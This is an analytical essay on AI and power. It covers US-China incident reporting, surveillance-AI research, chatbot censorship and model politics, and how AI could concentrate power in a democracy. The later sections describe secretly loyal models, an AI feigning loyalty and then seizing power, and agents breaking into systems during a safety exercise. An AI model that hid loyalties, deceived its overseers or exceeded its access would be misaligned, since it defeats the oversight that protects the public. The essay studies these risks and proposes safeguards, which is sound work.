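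The warning channel needs reporting rules as well as an agreement between leaders. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says one likely trigger would be an AI agent that gains unauthorised access to computers in the other country. A break-in of this kind has already happened within the West, when nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise in July 2026. Triolo says each government would first have to make its own companies report such incidents, and the two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other. By mid-November the governments had not published a threshold or said who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

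Other analysts interviewed by VOA suggest what the threshold might be. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI, and says both leaders should quickly be told of anything that affects the control of nuclear weapons. The distinction matters because a government has good reason to report an accident it wants the other side to understand, but no reason to report an attack it ordered.

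Chris McGuire, a former official on the US National Security Council, thinks the September results may be close to the most that US-China relations allow. He argues that the United States is ahead but China is near enough to believe it can catch up, so neither wants to accept limits. He still values the talks as a way for each side to understand the risks and build some confidence. Days before the Shenzhen summit, Washington tightened its restrictions on Chinese access to AI technology, and China threatened countermeasures. The summit went ahead anyway, which suggests that both governments can keep talking while they compete, as Altman assumed in his op-ed.

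The arrangement offers other countries little. An alert could help them if it stopped a dangerous system from spreading, but they do not help set the threshold, and neither government has promised to pass on a warning. In dealing with Washington, China has accepted the kind of arrangement between leading powers that it criticises elsewhere.

### What countries outside both camps want

Some governments mainly want access to the best models and chips, others want their own computing capacity, and many want to help make the rules. A country can get one of these without the others, and the great powers are more willing to sell access than to share decisions.

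The UAE has obtained the most through access. It has a data-centre deal with OpenAI, and it benefited when Washington relaxed its restrictions on chip sales in 2026. A headline in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East attributed that change to Emirati support in the conflict with Iran. The chips will give the UAE far more computing capacity than most countries have, but Washington eased the restrictions as a favour to a partner and can tighten them again. Owning the data centre and its machines protects the UAE if a company closes its account, but gives it much less protection if a government stops the supply of replacements.

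African countries have much less to bargain with. Ethiopia and Cameroon were among the ten African states that signed in July 2026, and Togo sent its minister of digital transformation, Cina Lawson, to sign two weeks later. Joining requires little of a government and may bring training, Chinese models and a say in standards. It also gives the government an alternative to cite in negotiations with American companies. Whether membership gives African countries influence depends on the voting rules and on whether they act together, because none has technology that the organisation needs.

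Iran's requests in Beijing show how far members' aims can differ. Iranian officials wanted cheap access without discrimination and attacked "unilateral coercive measures", a common term for American sanctions. They also asked for action against the military use of AI, but Russia and China, both large military powers, may be reluctant to accept limits on it.

Europe has gone furthest in making rules. The Council of Europe's *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) is a binding treaty, open to countries outside Europe, that requires its parties to keep their use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. But it has large gaps. States need not apply it to activities that protect their national security, which often include the most worrying government uses of AI. Each state may also choose how to deal with risks from private companies, including frontier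 developers.

La Verità argues that Europe should become as self-sufficient as possible but lacks its own chips, infrastructure and models. This is somewhat too bleak, because the French company Mistral makes capable models and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the machines that print the most advanced chips. Neither the United States nor China can therefore ignore Europe entirely. But ASML's position mostly gives European governments the power to refuse sales to others. It would not help them keep a hospital's AI system running if an American provider withdrew its model. For that they would need data centres and models of their own, or open weights from someone else.

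## Does AI strengthen authoritarian governments, and do models carry their makers' politics?

The argument that democracies must lead in AI depends on the claims that authoritarian governments can use AI to entrench themselves and that models carry the politics of the country that makes them. There is good evidence for both, most of it from China. But democracies use and sell some of the same surveillance tools, and American models have political leanings too.

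### Protest and facial recognition in China

Total surveillance used to be expensive because it required large numbers of human informants. Etzioni, in his GeekWire column, cites the historian Yuval Noah Harari's argument that AI removes this cost. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) tests whether facial recognition gives the Chinese police more political control, and whether the companies that sell it to them also benefit.

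They counted 9,267 protests, public demands and political threats in China between 2014 and 2020, using GDELT, a database of events in news reports. They then searched nearly three million Chinese government contracts from 2013 to 2019 for deals with 7,837 facial-recognition companies, and found 28,023 purchases by police and other public security agencies. In one, from 2018, a city police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that would cover at least 30 million people.

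Chinese police bought more facial recognition AI and more cameras after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture (an administrative area one level below a province) rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how much it usually varies, facial recognition purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Purchases had risen only slightly before the unrest. Something else, such as a booming local economy, might have caused both increases, so the economists also predicted unrest from local weather, which affects whether people take to the streets, combined with whether there was unrest elsewhere in China that day. This gave a larger estimate, between 0.35 and 0.38. A year after buying the AI, police were hiring fewer officers, and more of the new recruits had desk jobs.

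It is harder to show that the AI reduced protest, because police tend to buy it where they expect trouble. Beraja and colleagues therefore asked whether weather that usually leads to unrest had less effect in places where the police already owned more AI. Their main estimate is roughly

unrest = 0.92 × weather − 0.23 × weather × police AI + other terms

In a prefecture with average past purchases of police AI, one more unit of "protest weather", the amount of unrest that local conditions would predict, raises actual unrest by 0.92 units. In a prefecture with purchases one standard deviation above the average, it raises unrest by 0.69 units, a quarter less. Facial recognition combined with cameras cut the effect by about half, while cameras alone did little. AI bought by hospitals, schools and public banks made no clear difference, which suggests that the reduction came from police use rather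 than from better local government in general.

This is the weaker half of the evidence on control. Two of the four versions of the estimate are statistically significant only by the loosest conventional standard. Although the weather is close to random, the police's stock of AI is not, so prefectures that bought a lot of it may also have repressed protest in other ways that the economists could not measure. The result held when they accounted for some differences between prefectures, including police hiring and earlier unrest. They do not think AI is the main reason for China's political stability.

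The companies gained more clearly. Beraja and colleagues followed firms that won their first police contract in a prefecture that had just had more unrest than usual. Within two years, these firms had produced about ten more software products, an increase of nearly half, and about five of them were for commercial customers. The firms also became three times as likely to start exporting. They had not been growing unusually fast before the contract, and contracts from other government bodies in the same places had a smaller effect. Firms without contracts did not seem to suffer.

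The measure of innovation is generous because it counts registered software products and major upgrades, few of which would be breakthroughs. The economists also found only 176 export deals among all 7,837 firms. Even so, the result weakens Altman's premise that political freedom gives the United States its lead. Repression created a market, and the companies that served it became better at selling to other customers. Government demand can also advance technology in a democracy, and Beraja and colleagues cite the American military research that led to the internet.

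### Who sells surveillance, and who buys it

Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025), in *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, studied such companies' sales abroad. They used company announcements and news reports to identify 1,636 deals for surveillance AI between 2008 and 2021, in which firms from 36 countries sold to buyers in 136. China had the most export deals, with 250, followed by the United States with 215. Germany was the second-largest exporter, after China, of "smart city" systems such as the Safe City network that Huawei promoted in Laos.

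Democracies also bought a lot of surveillance AI. The average mature democracy made 18.2 import deals for it, against 8.5 for the average autocracy or weak democracy. These totals partly reflect wealth, so the economists compared surveillance AI with trade in other advanced technologies, such as robots and genomic products. Autocracies and weak democracies bought an unusually large amount of surveillance AI by that comparison, and they were especially likely to buy it from China. By simple division, China accounted for about 26 percent of their deals and 9 percent of mature democracies' deals. American exports showed no measurable tilt toward either group.

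American companies might have kept quiet about sales to repressive governments, which would make China look worse by comparison. Beraja and colleagues found that some did announce such sales, including one to Kuwait, and the results barely changed when they left out American exports. It is still hard to tell from a count of deals how much equipment was sold or how buyers used it.

Autocracies and weak democracies bought more surveillance AI from China in years of domestic unrest, but did not buy more of other advanced technologies. Their political institutions also weakened in those years, though this doesn't show that the technology weakened them. A government that has decided to crack down may buy cameras and harass judges for the same reason, and Beraja and colleagues describe the purchases as part of a wider effort to consolidate control. Mature democracies did not buy more surveillance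 AI in years of unrest, and the researchers found no decline in electoral institutions when these countries imported the same technology.

The two studies together support a limited version of the claim that AI strengthens authoritarian governments. Facial recognition helps governments that already want to suppress protest, and China has specialised in supplying it to them. But this technology is older than the AI at the centre of this dispute and doesn't require a frontier model, so Amodei's plan to withhold the most advanced chips would do little to stop authoritarian governments from using it.

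### Six systems from Amsterdam to Xinjiang

If surveillance AI serves whatever a government already wants, a democracy's laws and courts should restrain how its own police use it. In *From Democracies to Autocracies*, Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) expected systems in democracies and autocracies to differ greatly. They chose six systems that used AI for surveillance, predicting crime or threats, or controlling information. They selected them to cover a range of political regimes, and required enough public documents in English to follow each system from its conception to its current state.

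| System | Where and for what | What Sania and colleagues report |
|---|---|---|
| Flock Safety licence-plate cameras | United States, policing | Cameras in more than 6,000 cities; police must log a reason for each search but often write something vague |
| Live facial recognition vans | United Kingdom, policing | 13 police forces use them; operators have wide discretion |
| SlimmeCheck | Amsterdam, detecting welfare fraud | In tests it wrongly flagged foreign and non-Western applicants more often; the city dropped it |
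| Lavender | Israel, choosing military targets in Gaza | An error margin of 10 percent; reportedly no longer in use |
| Integrated Joint Operations Platform | Xinjiang, China, policing | Combines medical, location, biometric and other data on Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority |
| Sfera | Moscow, metro payments by facial recognition | Led to the detention of 141 people over protests by 2022 |

They found several of the same features in both kinds of regime. Police and other agencies pooled data that people had given for other purposes. The American licence-plate network connects to national crime databases that are often out of date, and Sfera draws on passport records and public services. Rules also had gaps where they were most needed. Russia's 2022 law on biometric data exempts law enforcement and intelligence agencies, while Britain relies on scattered recommendations for facial recognition.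 In the United States, private camera owners share data informally with police, which lets federal agencies get around state limits on the data.

Human checks were often weak too. The Israeli military says analysts verify that each target meets the criteria of international law. But Sania and colleagues cite investigative reports that analysts spent about 20 seconds per target, mainly to confirm that the person was male.

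The study can refute the idea that these features occur only under authoritarian governments, since that takes just one counterexample, but it can't show that the type of government makes no difference. Its six cases include only one or two examples of each kind of regime, and the researchers picked systems that already raised concerns. They looked for features that help repression and left those that restrain it for later work. They also didn't weigh the systems by scale or harm, although the Xinjiang platform contributed to mass detention and SlimmeCheck never got past a trial.

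SlimmeCheck's shutdown is some evidence that oversight can work. Amsterdam published its test results, auditors found bias, and officials ended the system because it performed worse than the existing process. The Chinese and Russian systems are both still expanding, but so are the British vans and the American cameras. Lavender is hard to place in any comparison of regimes, because Israel holds competitive elections but the people in Gaza whom the system assessed could not vote in them.

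The Xinjiang platform also shows that repression may need little artificial intelligence. Its cameras use advanced image recognition, but according to reports cited by Sania and colleagues, people are selected for detention using simple rules. Officials can enter a donation to a mosque as a relevant fact.

### What Chinese chatbots leave out

Generative AI gives governments another form of control, because people now ask chatbots questions they used to type into a search engine. Chinese regulators enforce their 2023 rules on what public AI services may say. Pan and Xu (2026) report in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* that 238 services completed the required registration in 2024. Teams from the internet regulator have audited how models answer politically sensitive questions. After a campaign in 2025, the regulator announced that one developer, BaiChuan,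 had stopped using questionable data sources and that others had become better at blocking sensitive content.

Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese models and five American ones, 100 times each. They took the topics from events censored on Chinese social media, Human Rights Watch reports, and Wikipedia pages blocked in China. When they asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused to answer 60 percent of the time, DeepSeek about 36 percent, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32 percent, and ChatGLM 10 percent. The American models refused 0 to 2.8 percent of the time.

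They also counted answers that failed to convey the key facts. DeepSeek gave such answers about 22 percent of the time, and the American models 6 to 10 percent. BaiChuan and ChatGLM, at 8.3 percent, fell within the American models' range, though BaiChuan had refused most of the questions. Some wrong answers avoided the subject, for example by describing internet censorship as keeping the internet clean. Others were invented, as when one Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the dissident who won the Nobel Peace Prize and died in custody, as a Japanese scientist who worked on nuclear weapons technology.

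The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests models, has measured how often Chinese models repeat the Chinese Communist Party's claims. Its 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek used 190 questions on Chinese history and politics, according to the security news site iHLS. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that DeepSeek V3.1 agreed with misleading party talking points in 5 percent of its answers in English and 12 percent in Chinese. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) reports that DeepSeek's models gave four times as many inaccurate and misleading responses as the American models in the test.

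Later in 2025 CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from Moonshot, on a larger set of questions. In Chinese, its answers agreed with about 26 percent of the party's talking points, compared with 7 percent in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. An updated version of DeepSeek's R1 scored about as high in Chinese. Because the questions had changed, these figures can't show whether Chinese models became more or less censored over the year. CAISI's May 2026 report on DeepSeek V4 Pro covers capability and cost but gives no censorship results.

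CAISI is not a neutral source. The South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* notes that the Trump administration's AI plan had asked for tests of whether Chinese models follow state narratives. According to MeriTalk, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the results as a contest of "American vs. adversary AI". But the academic studies support CAISI's general finding. Its rates look much lower than Pan and Xu's partly because they measure something different. A model that refuses to discuss Liu Xiaobo, for example, withholds information without repeating a talking point.

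Counting refusals may also miss much of the censorship. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025), an audit of DeepSeek, found few refusals but many answers that left out or reframed material. On sensitive questions, DeepSeek's models sometimes included points in their written reasoning that they omitted from the final answer. This happened most often when a question mentioned the Chinese government or used language that might mobilise people.

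### Is the law the cause?

A difference between Chinese and American models doesn't by itself prove that the Chinese state caused it. Chinese developers may have used different data, had less money, or served customers who wanted something else. Pan and Xu looked for evidence of these explanations.

The models refused more often in Chinese than in English, but this gap was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and American models. This suggests that the training text is not the main cause, because decades of censorship have removed a lot from Chinese websites, and a model shaped mainly by that text should censor much more when it works in Chinese. The gap between Chinese and American models also shrank considerably on 30 topics that people in China can discuss more freely. If the Chinese models were simply less capable or more cautious, they should have refused those harmless questions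 too.

The version of ChatGLM that Pan and Xu tested came out before the rules took effect in August 2023, and it refused far less often than the other Chinese models, which may be a further sign that the rules increased censorship. But ChatGLM also came from an academic project, which might explain its openness. Pan and Xu say their study does not prove that regulation caused the censorship.

State pressure is still the most likely main cause. Developers face a law that forbids certain content, a regulator that tests for it, and penalties if they fail, and their models mostly refuse questions on subjects the state restricts. The studies do not show how much of this comes from specific orders and how much from companies' own caution. Pan and Xu found one refusal that officials probably did not ask for. DeepSeek would not give travel advice about a section of the Great Wall, possibly because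 nearby rock inscriptions praise Mao Zedong.

### Do the restrictions survive outside China?

Restrictions that a developer trains into a model can remain in its weights, but a filter on questions and answers in the company's own app is not included when the weights are shared. Pan and Xu found signs of both. Models refused many requests even when tested through programming interfaces instead of the consumer apps. When Pan and Xu used the apps by hand, whole conversations could also disappear.

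*Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of how models discuss Taiwan, cites 2025 research by Naseh and colleagues that compared DeepSeek's online service with copies run locally. The two differed in some respects, but DeepSeek's R1 model avoided political questions in several languages, and smaller models distilled from it inherited this behavior. A hospital or ministry that runs a Chinese model on its own servers therefore avoids the company's filters but still gets some of the behavior the company trained into the model.

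Retraining can probably remove some of this. Rozado (2024), in *The political preferences of LLMs*, moved models toward chosen positions on the political spectrum with a modest amount of extra training. Restoring missing facts could be harder than changing opinions if a model never learned those facts. But the written reasoning of DeepSeek's models suggests that they have sometimes learned the facts they leave out, in which case a developer only has to train them to include those facts.

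The developer also has to notice the problem. Pan and Xu worry that foreign companies will build search tools and assistants on Chinese models and pass on the censorship without realising it. *DeepSeek for healthcare* reports that DeepSeek, when asked about lead poisoning cases in Shaanxi province, defended suppressing protests by the parents and restricting news coverage. Health officials who used such a model for policy advice might check its medical facts carefully but never think to check its answers about protest.

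### American models have politics too

Pan and Xu's questions were a harder test for Chinese models than for American ones, because no American law forbids discussing Liu Xiaobo. A fairer comparison would also include subjects that American companies avoid.

*What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (Noels, Bied and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 Western, Chinese and Russian models by asking about a wide range of political figures in the six official languages of the United Nations. It found both refusals and selective omissions in models from all three regions, mostly on subjects that were sensitive for the company's home audience. Western models therefore also withhold political information, but this doesn't show that they do so as much as Chinese and Russian models, or for the same reasons.

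American models also have political leanings. Rozado gave 11 political orientation tests to 24 chatbots, both open and closed, and most came out left of centre. He also tested five models that had not had the extra training that makes a model conversational. They did not lean left in the same way, so companies might add the slant during that training, but these models' answers were too incoherent for him to be sure.

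In *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026) used a less artificial test. They had 19 models describe 3,991 politically relevant people and measured how favourable each description was. The descriptions varied with the region a model came from and the language of the question. American models also differed among themselves over progressive values, and Chinese models made for foreign users differed from those made for people in China.

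An American who dislikes one chatbot's slant can choose another, and an American company can publish a model that contradicts the president. Chinese companies' models can differ too, but every AI service offered to the public in China has to obey the same list of forbidden content. A company's slant and a state's censorship are both political, but only a state can impose its restrictions on every company.

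The US government has also started to put pressure on AI companies. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which tells federal agencies to buy only language models that meet its standards of truthfulness and ideological neutrality. The order does not restrict what companies offer the public, so it is much narrower than the Chinese rules. But a company that wants government contracts may find it easier to adjust one model for everyone than to maintain two. Neither Rozado nor Buyl and colleagues set out to measure this effect. To detect it, researchers would need to compare versions of the same American model from before and after the order, and check whether rival companies had moved in the same direction.

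Altman was therefore right that a country exporting AI also exports values, and this is as true of American models as of Chinese ones. A government that replaces DeepSeek with ChatGPT gets a model that will discuss the Chinese Communist Party's crimes. It also gets political judgments that a company in San Francisco made and can revise, and neither the government nor its citizens have a say in them.

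## How could AI concentrate power inside a democracy?

Anyone who tries to seize power unlawfully in a democracy needs many helpers, and each of them can refuse. AI that could do the helpers' work would weaken this check, even if elections and courts continued as before. Nobody has yet built AI that could replace all the helpers, so there is little direct evidence for this argument, which relies on the history of coups and on reasoning about incentives.

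### Rulers and the people they need

Dean Ball, who leads OpenAI's Strategic Futures team, made the argument in an August 2026 essay on the team's new blog. The essay gives his own views, not the company's. FAI's *Dean Ball Joins OpenAI as Head of Strategic Futures* (2026), an announcement by his colleagues at a think tank, says he co-wrote the White House's AI Action Plan.

Ball (2026), in *Introducing Intelligence Age*, starts from the premise that governments rule by force, which has always required soldiers, police and a large bureaucracy, all funded by taxes on what people earn and produce. A ruler therefore needs many people to cooperate, and they can demand something in return. Ball describes the modern state as the product of this long bargaining.

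AI could end a ruler's dependence on soldiers, officials and workers. The ruler could control a city with autonomous weapons instead of willing soldiers, run most of a ministry with software, and draw the state's revenue from data centres instead of wages. A ruler who no longer needs people's cooperation loses little when they refuse it, and has less reason to bargain with them.

Ball thinks people could lose their power this way while still voting. A court ruling against a president has force because officials and soldiers will obey the court. If the machines that replace them obey only the president, the constitution becomes what James Madison, one of its framers, called a "parchment barrier".

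The point about taxes has a partial precedent. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) compares it with the "resource curse", in which governments that live off oil or minerals often become less accountable because they don't need their citizens to prosper. But Norway was a settled democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Its governments still needed Norwegian officials and soldiers, however, while AI might replace taxpayers, officials and soldiers within a short period.

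### A worked illustration

Suppose that each person needed for an unlawful plan refuses with a probability of 1 percent, that they all decide independently, and that a single refusal stops the plan. With n people, the plan succeeds only if all of them go along with it:

chance of success = 0.99ⁿ

If each person involved in a plan independently has a 1 percent chance of refusing, and one refusal is enough to stop it, a plan that needs 500 people succeeds 0.7 percent of the time. If AI does most of the work and the plan needs only 20 people, it succeeds 82 percent of the time.

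These numbers are invented, and the result depends heavily on the assumptions. The table shows how it changes if the planners can replace up to five people who refuse, or if everyone follows the same commander or rumour, so that all refuse or none do.

| Assumption | Success with 500 people | Success with 20 people |
|---|---|---|
| Any refusal stops the plan | 0.7% | 82% |
| The planners can replace up to five refusers | 62% | over 99.9% |
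| All refuse together or none do | 99% | 99% |

Needing fewer people never hurts the planners, but it can help them much less than the first row suggests. A single refusal often doesn't stop an order. In October 1973 President Richard Nixon ordered the firing of the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general and then his deputy refused and left office, but the next official in line carried out the order. The refusals still hurt Nixon, because the public saw them as a sign that something was wrong. The calculation leaves out the delay and publicity that refusals can cause. It also doesn't account for a plotter's ability to choose loyal helpers, or for possible resistance from people outside the plan.

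Resistance from people outside the plot matters greatly because some coups have needed very few participants. Davidson and colleagues note that 60 troops deposed the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967, and that ten soldiers carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. Groups this small can succeed when the rest of the army stays out. Coup attempts are rare in mature democracies because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. AI would therefore weaken the check on coups most if it replaced both the people who would resist a coup and those who would have to help.

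### Three ways AI could help a small group

Davidson and colleagues consider AI that surpasses top human experts at skills useful for seizing power, such as designing weapons, planning strategy and hacking computers. They think leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials are the most likely to use it to stage a coup, but they don't say how many of them would want to.

The most visible danger is AI that is openly loyal to one leader. In one scenario, a military threatened by a rival rushes to buy robots to replace soldiers. The developers train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state, but never settle which takes priority when they conflict. Later the robots carry out an illegal order. This can happen without anyone planning a coup at the start. Heads of state have real authority over the armed forces, and it is hard to write a rule for a constitutional crisis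 in which two authorities disagree about what is legal. An AI system may also have less information about the situation than a soldier would, which makes it easier to deceive.

An AI system could also have a hidden loyalty, appearing to serve an institution while working for someone else. Today a company's chief executive would need skilled engineers to build this into a model, and their colleagues might notice. If AI systems did the engineering, the executive could order them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him, and each generation could pass that loyalty to the next. Years later, an army might buy weapons designed by one of these systems. Researchers have already trained models that hide their aims until they can act on them, but in April 2025 Davidson and colleagues described such deception as basic and easy to discover.

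A small group could also gain exclusive access to the strongest systems. Rising costs might drive other developers out, or a government might merge developers' projects for security reasons. Within a company, executives might demand unrestricted use of models that their employees can use only under supervision. Once AI can do AI research, fewer employees would need access to those models.

The size of the resulting advantage depends on how fast AI would then improve itself. Davidson estimates a 40 percent chance that, in the first four months after AI fully takes over AI research, better software alone would bring as much progress as the previous three years. In that case, a four-month lead would be like the gap between GPT-2, which could barely write a coherent page, and ChatGPT. This is one researcher's forecast of something that has never happened, so it helps explain why a short lead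 might matter but is little evidence of how likely such a lead is.

Different developers keep taking first place on Epoch AI's index, so a monopoly doesn't seem to be forming. But Davidson and colleagues predicted that developers would withhold their models' most dangerous capabilities from the public, and Anthropic did this when it released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners. Many employees and outside companies still used the model, which is far from one executive having sole access.

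### From an advantage to a takeover

If armed forces come to rely on autonomous weapons, a leader could use weapons loyal to them to seize power, or someone could activate a secret loyalty built into the weapons. A group with far better hacking tools than anyone else could take control of some weapons and disable the rest. This would be easier if one company's AI had designed most of the weapons and repeated the same flaws in them. In the most speculative scenario, the head of a company with many factories and robots secretly builds an army of drones. AI would replace the workers who might report this, but the project would still need materials and power, which other people might notice.

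An elected leader can also concentrate power without robots by removing the checks on it one at a time, which political scientists call backsliding. Davidson and colleagues cite Venezuela, Hungary and Poland, where this happened without advanced AI. Governments often have legal powers that they lack the staff to use fully. With cheap AI labour, a leader could enforce every minor rule against his opponents, or replace the staff of an electoral commission with software that he controls. AI might also help him win elections by giving him better strategic advice than his rivals can get.

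Backsliding is the most plausible of these routes, because it has happened before and would need much less from AI than the others. It depends on AI replacing people, and there is already a small example of this. In a study by Beraja and colleagues, Chinese police forces that bought facial recognition were hiring fewer officers a year later.

### Could AI systems refuse instead?

Davidson and colleagues propose rules for AI, technical measures to enforce the rules, and a wider distribution of access and authority. Under the rules, AI would be trained to refuse some requests, which would restore some of the old check on power. Developers already train models to follow documents called model specs, which describe how a model should behave. These specs could require AI to obey the law and to refuse to help anyone bypass a developer's security or insert hidden loyalties into a model. Contracts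 with governments could include similar terms, which a head of state could not change alone.

Soldiers each decide whether to obey an order, though they influence one another, while a thousand copies of one AI model may all respond alike to the same order and the same false story. If they do, and the model refuses such an order 90 percent of the time, adding more copies does little to raise the chance that at least one refuses. Davidson and colleagues therefore want armed forces to use AI from several independent developers, and to split command so that nobody controls enough systems to stage a coup.

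AI systems from different suppliers might still fail in the same way. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On The Adolescence of Technology* quotes Amodei's warning that companies broadly share their training methods, and that all AI systems may come to derive from a very small number of base models. Amodei was writing about AI that acts against people's wishes, but the same similarity could make one deceptive argument for a coup work on every system.

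Independent auditors would need to see a model's training data and inner workings to find hidden loyalties. Davidson and colleagues cite an experiment in which teams with access to the training data discovered a model's hidden objective, while a team that could only question the model missed it. A company would also need security measures that bind its own senior executives. For example, it could divide a model's development among separate teams and have several people review all the code. It could also store a digital fingerprint of the finished weights in several places, so that anyone who checked the weights against it would notice a change.

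How widely to share an AI system would depend on what it can do. Most people could have access to AI that gives strategic advice, since it is mostly useful and a leader's opponents would need it too. The people who secure important computer systems would get hacking tools before anyone else. Few people would have AI that designs weapons, but several parts of government would oversee it. Employees and auditors would keep access to AI that does AI research, because they couldn't otherwise detect what an executive had done with it.

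Davidson and colleagues admit that a leader strong enough to misuse AI may also be strong enough to remove these safeguards. They reply that other powerful people would resist some of the changes, and that many usurpers are opportunists. Someone who would never spend years creating the means for a coup might still use them if they already existed. This is a good reason to adopt safeguards early, before leaders know who would gain from their absence.

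Governments and companies will have reasons to resist safeguards on AI. Logging every use of a model slows researchers down and creates records that a court could demand. Military leaders may not want a weapon that judges whether their orders are lawful. Soldiers make that judgement now, and a state that replaces them must either give it to a machine or go without it.

### Concentration through wealth

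A small group could also gain power over a democracy by owning most of its economy. Davidson and colleagues estimate that about half of world output, roughly $50 trillion a year, pays for human labour. If AI did most of this work, the money would go mainly to the owners of AI systems, other capital and land. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper on the problems that very fast AI progress would create, points out that ownership is already more unequal than income. With AI doing most of the work, people without property could no longer catch up by working hard, unless governments redistributed some of the gains.

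Faster growth could also turn a small lead into a large one. Suppose two companies follow the same path, but one is always a single unit of time ahead. With ordinary exponential growth, where size equals eᵗ, the leader always stays about 2.7 times as large as the follower. In the paper's toy example growth itself accelerates, so that size equals e raised to the power t². The ratio between the two is then

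leader ÷ follower = e^((t+1)² − t²) = e^(2t+1)

The leader is about 20 times as large as the follower at t = 1 and about 150 times as large at t = 2, even though the follower does what the leader did one unit of time earlier.

In practice, growth would run into shortages of energy, materials and chips. A follower can also sometimes avoid some of the cost of development by copying the leader, as Chinese developers have done by distilling American models. The leader could hold followers back by buying up scarce minerals and the best sites for power plants, filing patents on an enormous scale, or using its influence to shape regulations in its favour.

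Davidson and colleagues mention, but do not analyze, an extreme case in which a company with a monopoly on AI grows faster than the rest of the country until it owns nearly everything, perhaps without breaking any law. Training AI to refuse illegal orders would not stop this, because nobody would need to give one. A government could tax the company or break it up, but antitrust cases often take years, and American law allows a monopoly as long as the company does not behave anti-competitively.

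### Whom Amodei fears

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei listed who might use powerful AI to dominate others. He put the Chinese Communist Party first, democracies with advanced AI second, and AI companies further down. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes him as worrying about China because he considered it the country most likely to overtake the United States in AI, and because it already had an autocratic government and a high-tech surveillance state.

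He found it "somewhat awkward" to include companies like his own. They control large data centres and know best how to use their models, and some are in daily contact with tens or hundreds of millions of people. Axios quotes his warning that a company could use its products to "brainwash" its customers. In a podcast interview reported by Fortune (2026) the next month, he said he was at least somewhat uncomfortable with how much power a few people in the industry had gained, "almost overnight, almost by accident".

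Amodei's list covers danger to the whole world, so it isn't a ranking of who is most likely to overthrow a democracy. The Chinese Communist Party already rules its country, so it doesn't need a coup there. The entries relevant to a danger that starts inside a democracy are the government and the AI companies, which match two of the three groups that Davidson and colleagues name.

Amodei's main remedies suit governments better than companies. According to a published abstract of the essay, he wants legal limits on AI surveillance, which would restrain a democracy's own police, and export controls aimed at China. Neither would stop the head of an American AI company from giving a model a hidden loyalty. On companies, Axios quotes only his view that their governance "deserves a lot of scrutiny". He also recognized that they might not get it, because AI could earn trillions of dollars a year,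 which makes any restraint very hard to impose.

### Would citizens and institutions keep up?

AI could also help the people who hold leaders to account. A legislator could use it to search a huge budget for hidden spending, and a court could use it to review thousands of detention orders. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends building AI tools for better collective decisions before people urgently need them, and suggests that surveillance could expose a group plotting a coup. But surveillance is most useful to whoever already runs the government, including a president who may be plotting a coup.

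The rest of this objection depends on citizens and courts having AI nearly as good as the government's. Mowshowitz doubts such a balance would last. People keep one another in check partly because each can be in only one place at a time and their abilities are fairly similar. But one owner of AI can have orders of magnitude more hardware and copies than another, so a court with a good chatbot might be unable to restrain a government with a million copies of a better one.

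Institutions adapt and some leaders give up power voluntarily, but such habits took generations to form. Davidson and colleagues note that George Washington and most of the presidents after him chose not to seek a third term, and that the US Senate has kept the filibuster, which lets a minority block a bill, although a simple majority could abolish it.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that AI could compress a century of technical progress into a decade without making people think faster or legislatures meet more often. Robert F. Kennedy, who helped negotiate the end of the Cuban missile crisis, wrote afterwards that if the government had been forced to decide within 24 hours, it would have taken a much riskier course. Institutions are therefore much more likely to keep up if AI advances gradually.

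Davidson and colleagues accept that a usurper would also face a risk from the AI itself, which might only pretend to be loyal, help its owner take over, and then seize power for itself. This risk gives a careful leader reason to hesitate, but it is little comfort to everyone else, who would be even worse off if the leader went ahead.

### The case for a balance of power

One way to counter concentrated power is to give everyone the strongest AI. If people could use it without any restriction, a coup would be harder, but a mass-casualty attack might be easier. Ball rejects the most radical version of this approach because a world in which any malicious person can easily harm thousands or millions of others is badly balanced too. Amodei fears such harm most in biology, where he sees a serious risk of an attack that could kill millions.

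Ball prefers to have powers check one another so that no person or small group can dominate the rest. He says the American founders thought of government as something like a solar system, in which bodies of different sizes hold one another in place. He wants people to have broad control over the AI they use, even if this somewhat reduces security and economic growth, and to be held responsible for any misuse. He would limit collective restrictions to a "small but serious category of risks". He thinks AI actions that could injure bystanders or damage their property should be traceable to a responsible person or organisation, but that people should be able to use AI anonymously in many other settings.

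Boaz Barak, the OpenAI researcher who wants people to stay in charge by monitoring AI, reaches a similar conclusion in *All Watched Over* (2026). He writes that nobody should have a monopoly on intelligence, whether a government, a laboratory or the AI itself. In the 1960s computers were large, expensive and associated by many with the military, and hobbyists helped turn them into personal computers. Barak admits that AI is moving the other way, because better models need ever larger data centres. He therefore expects power to concentrate unless people, institutions and legislators choose otherwise.

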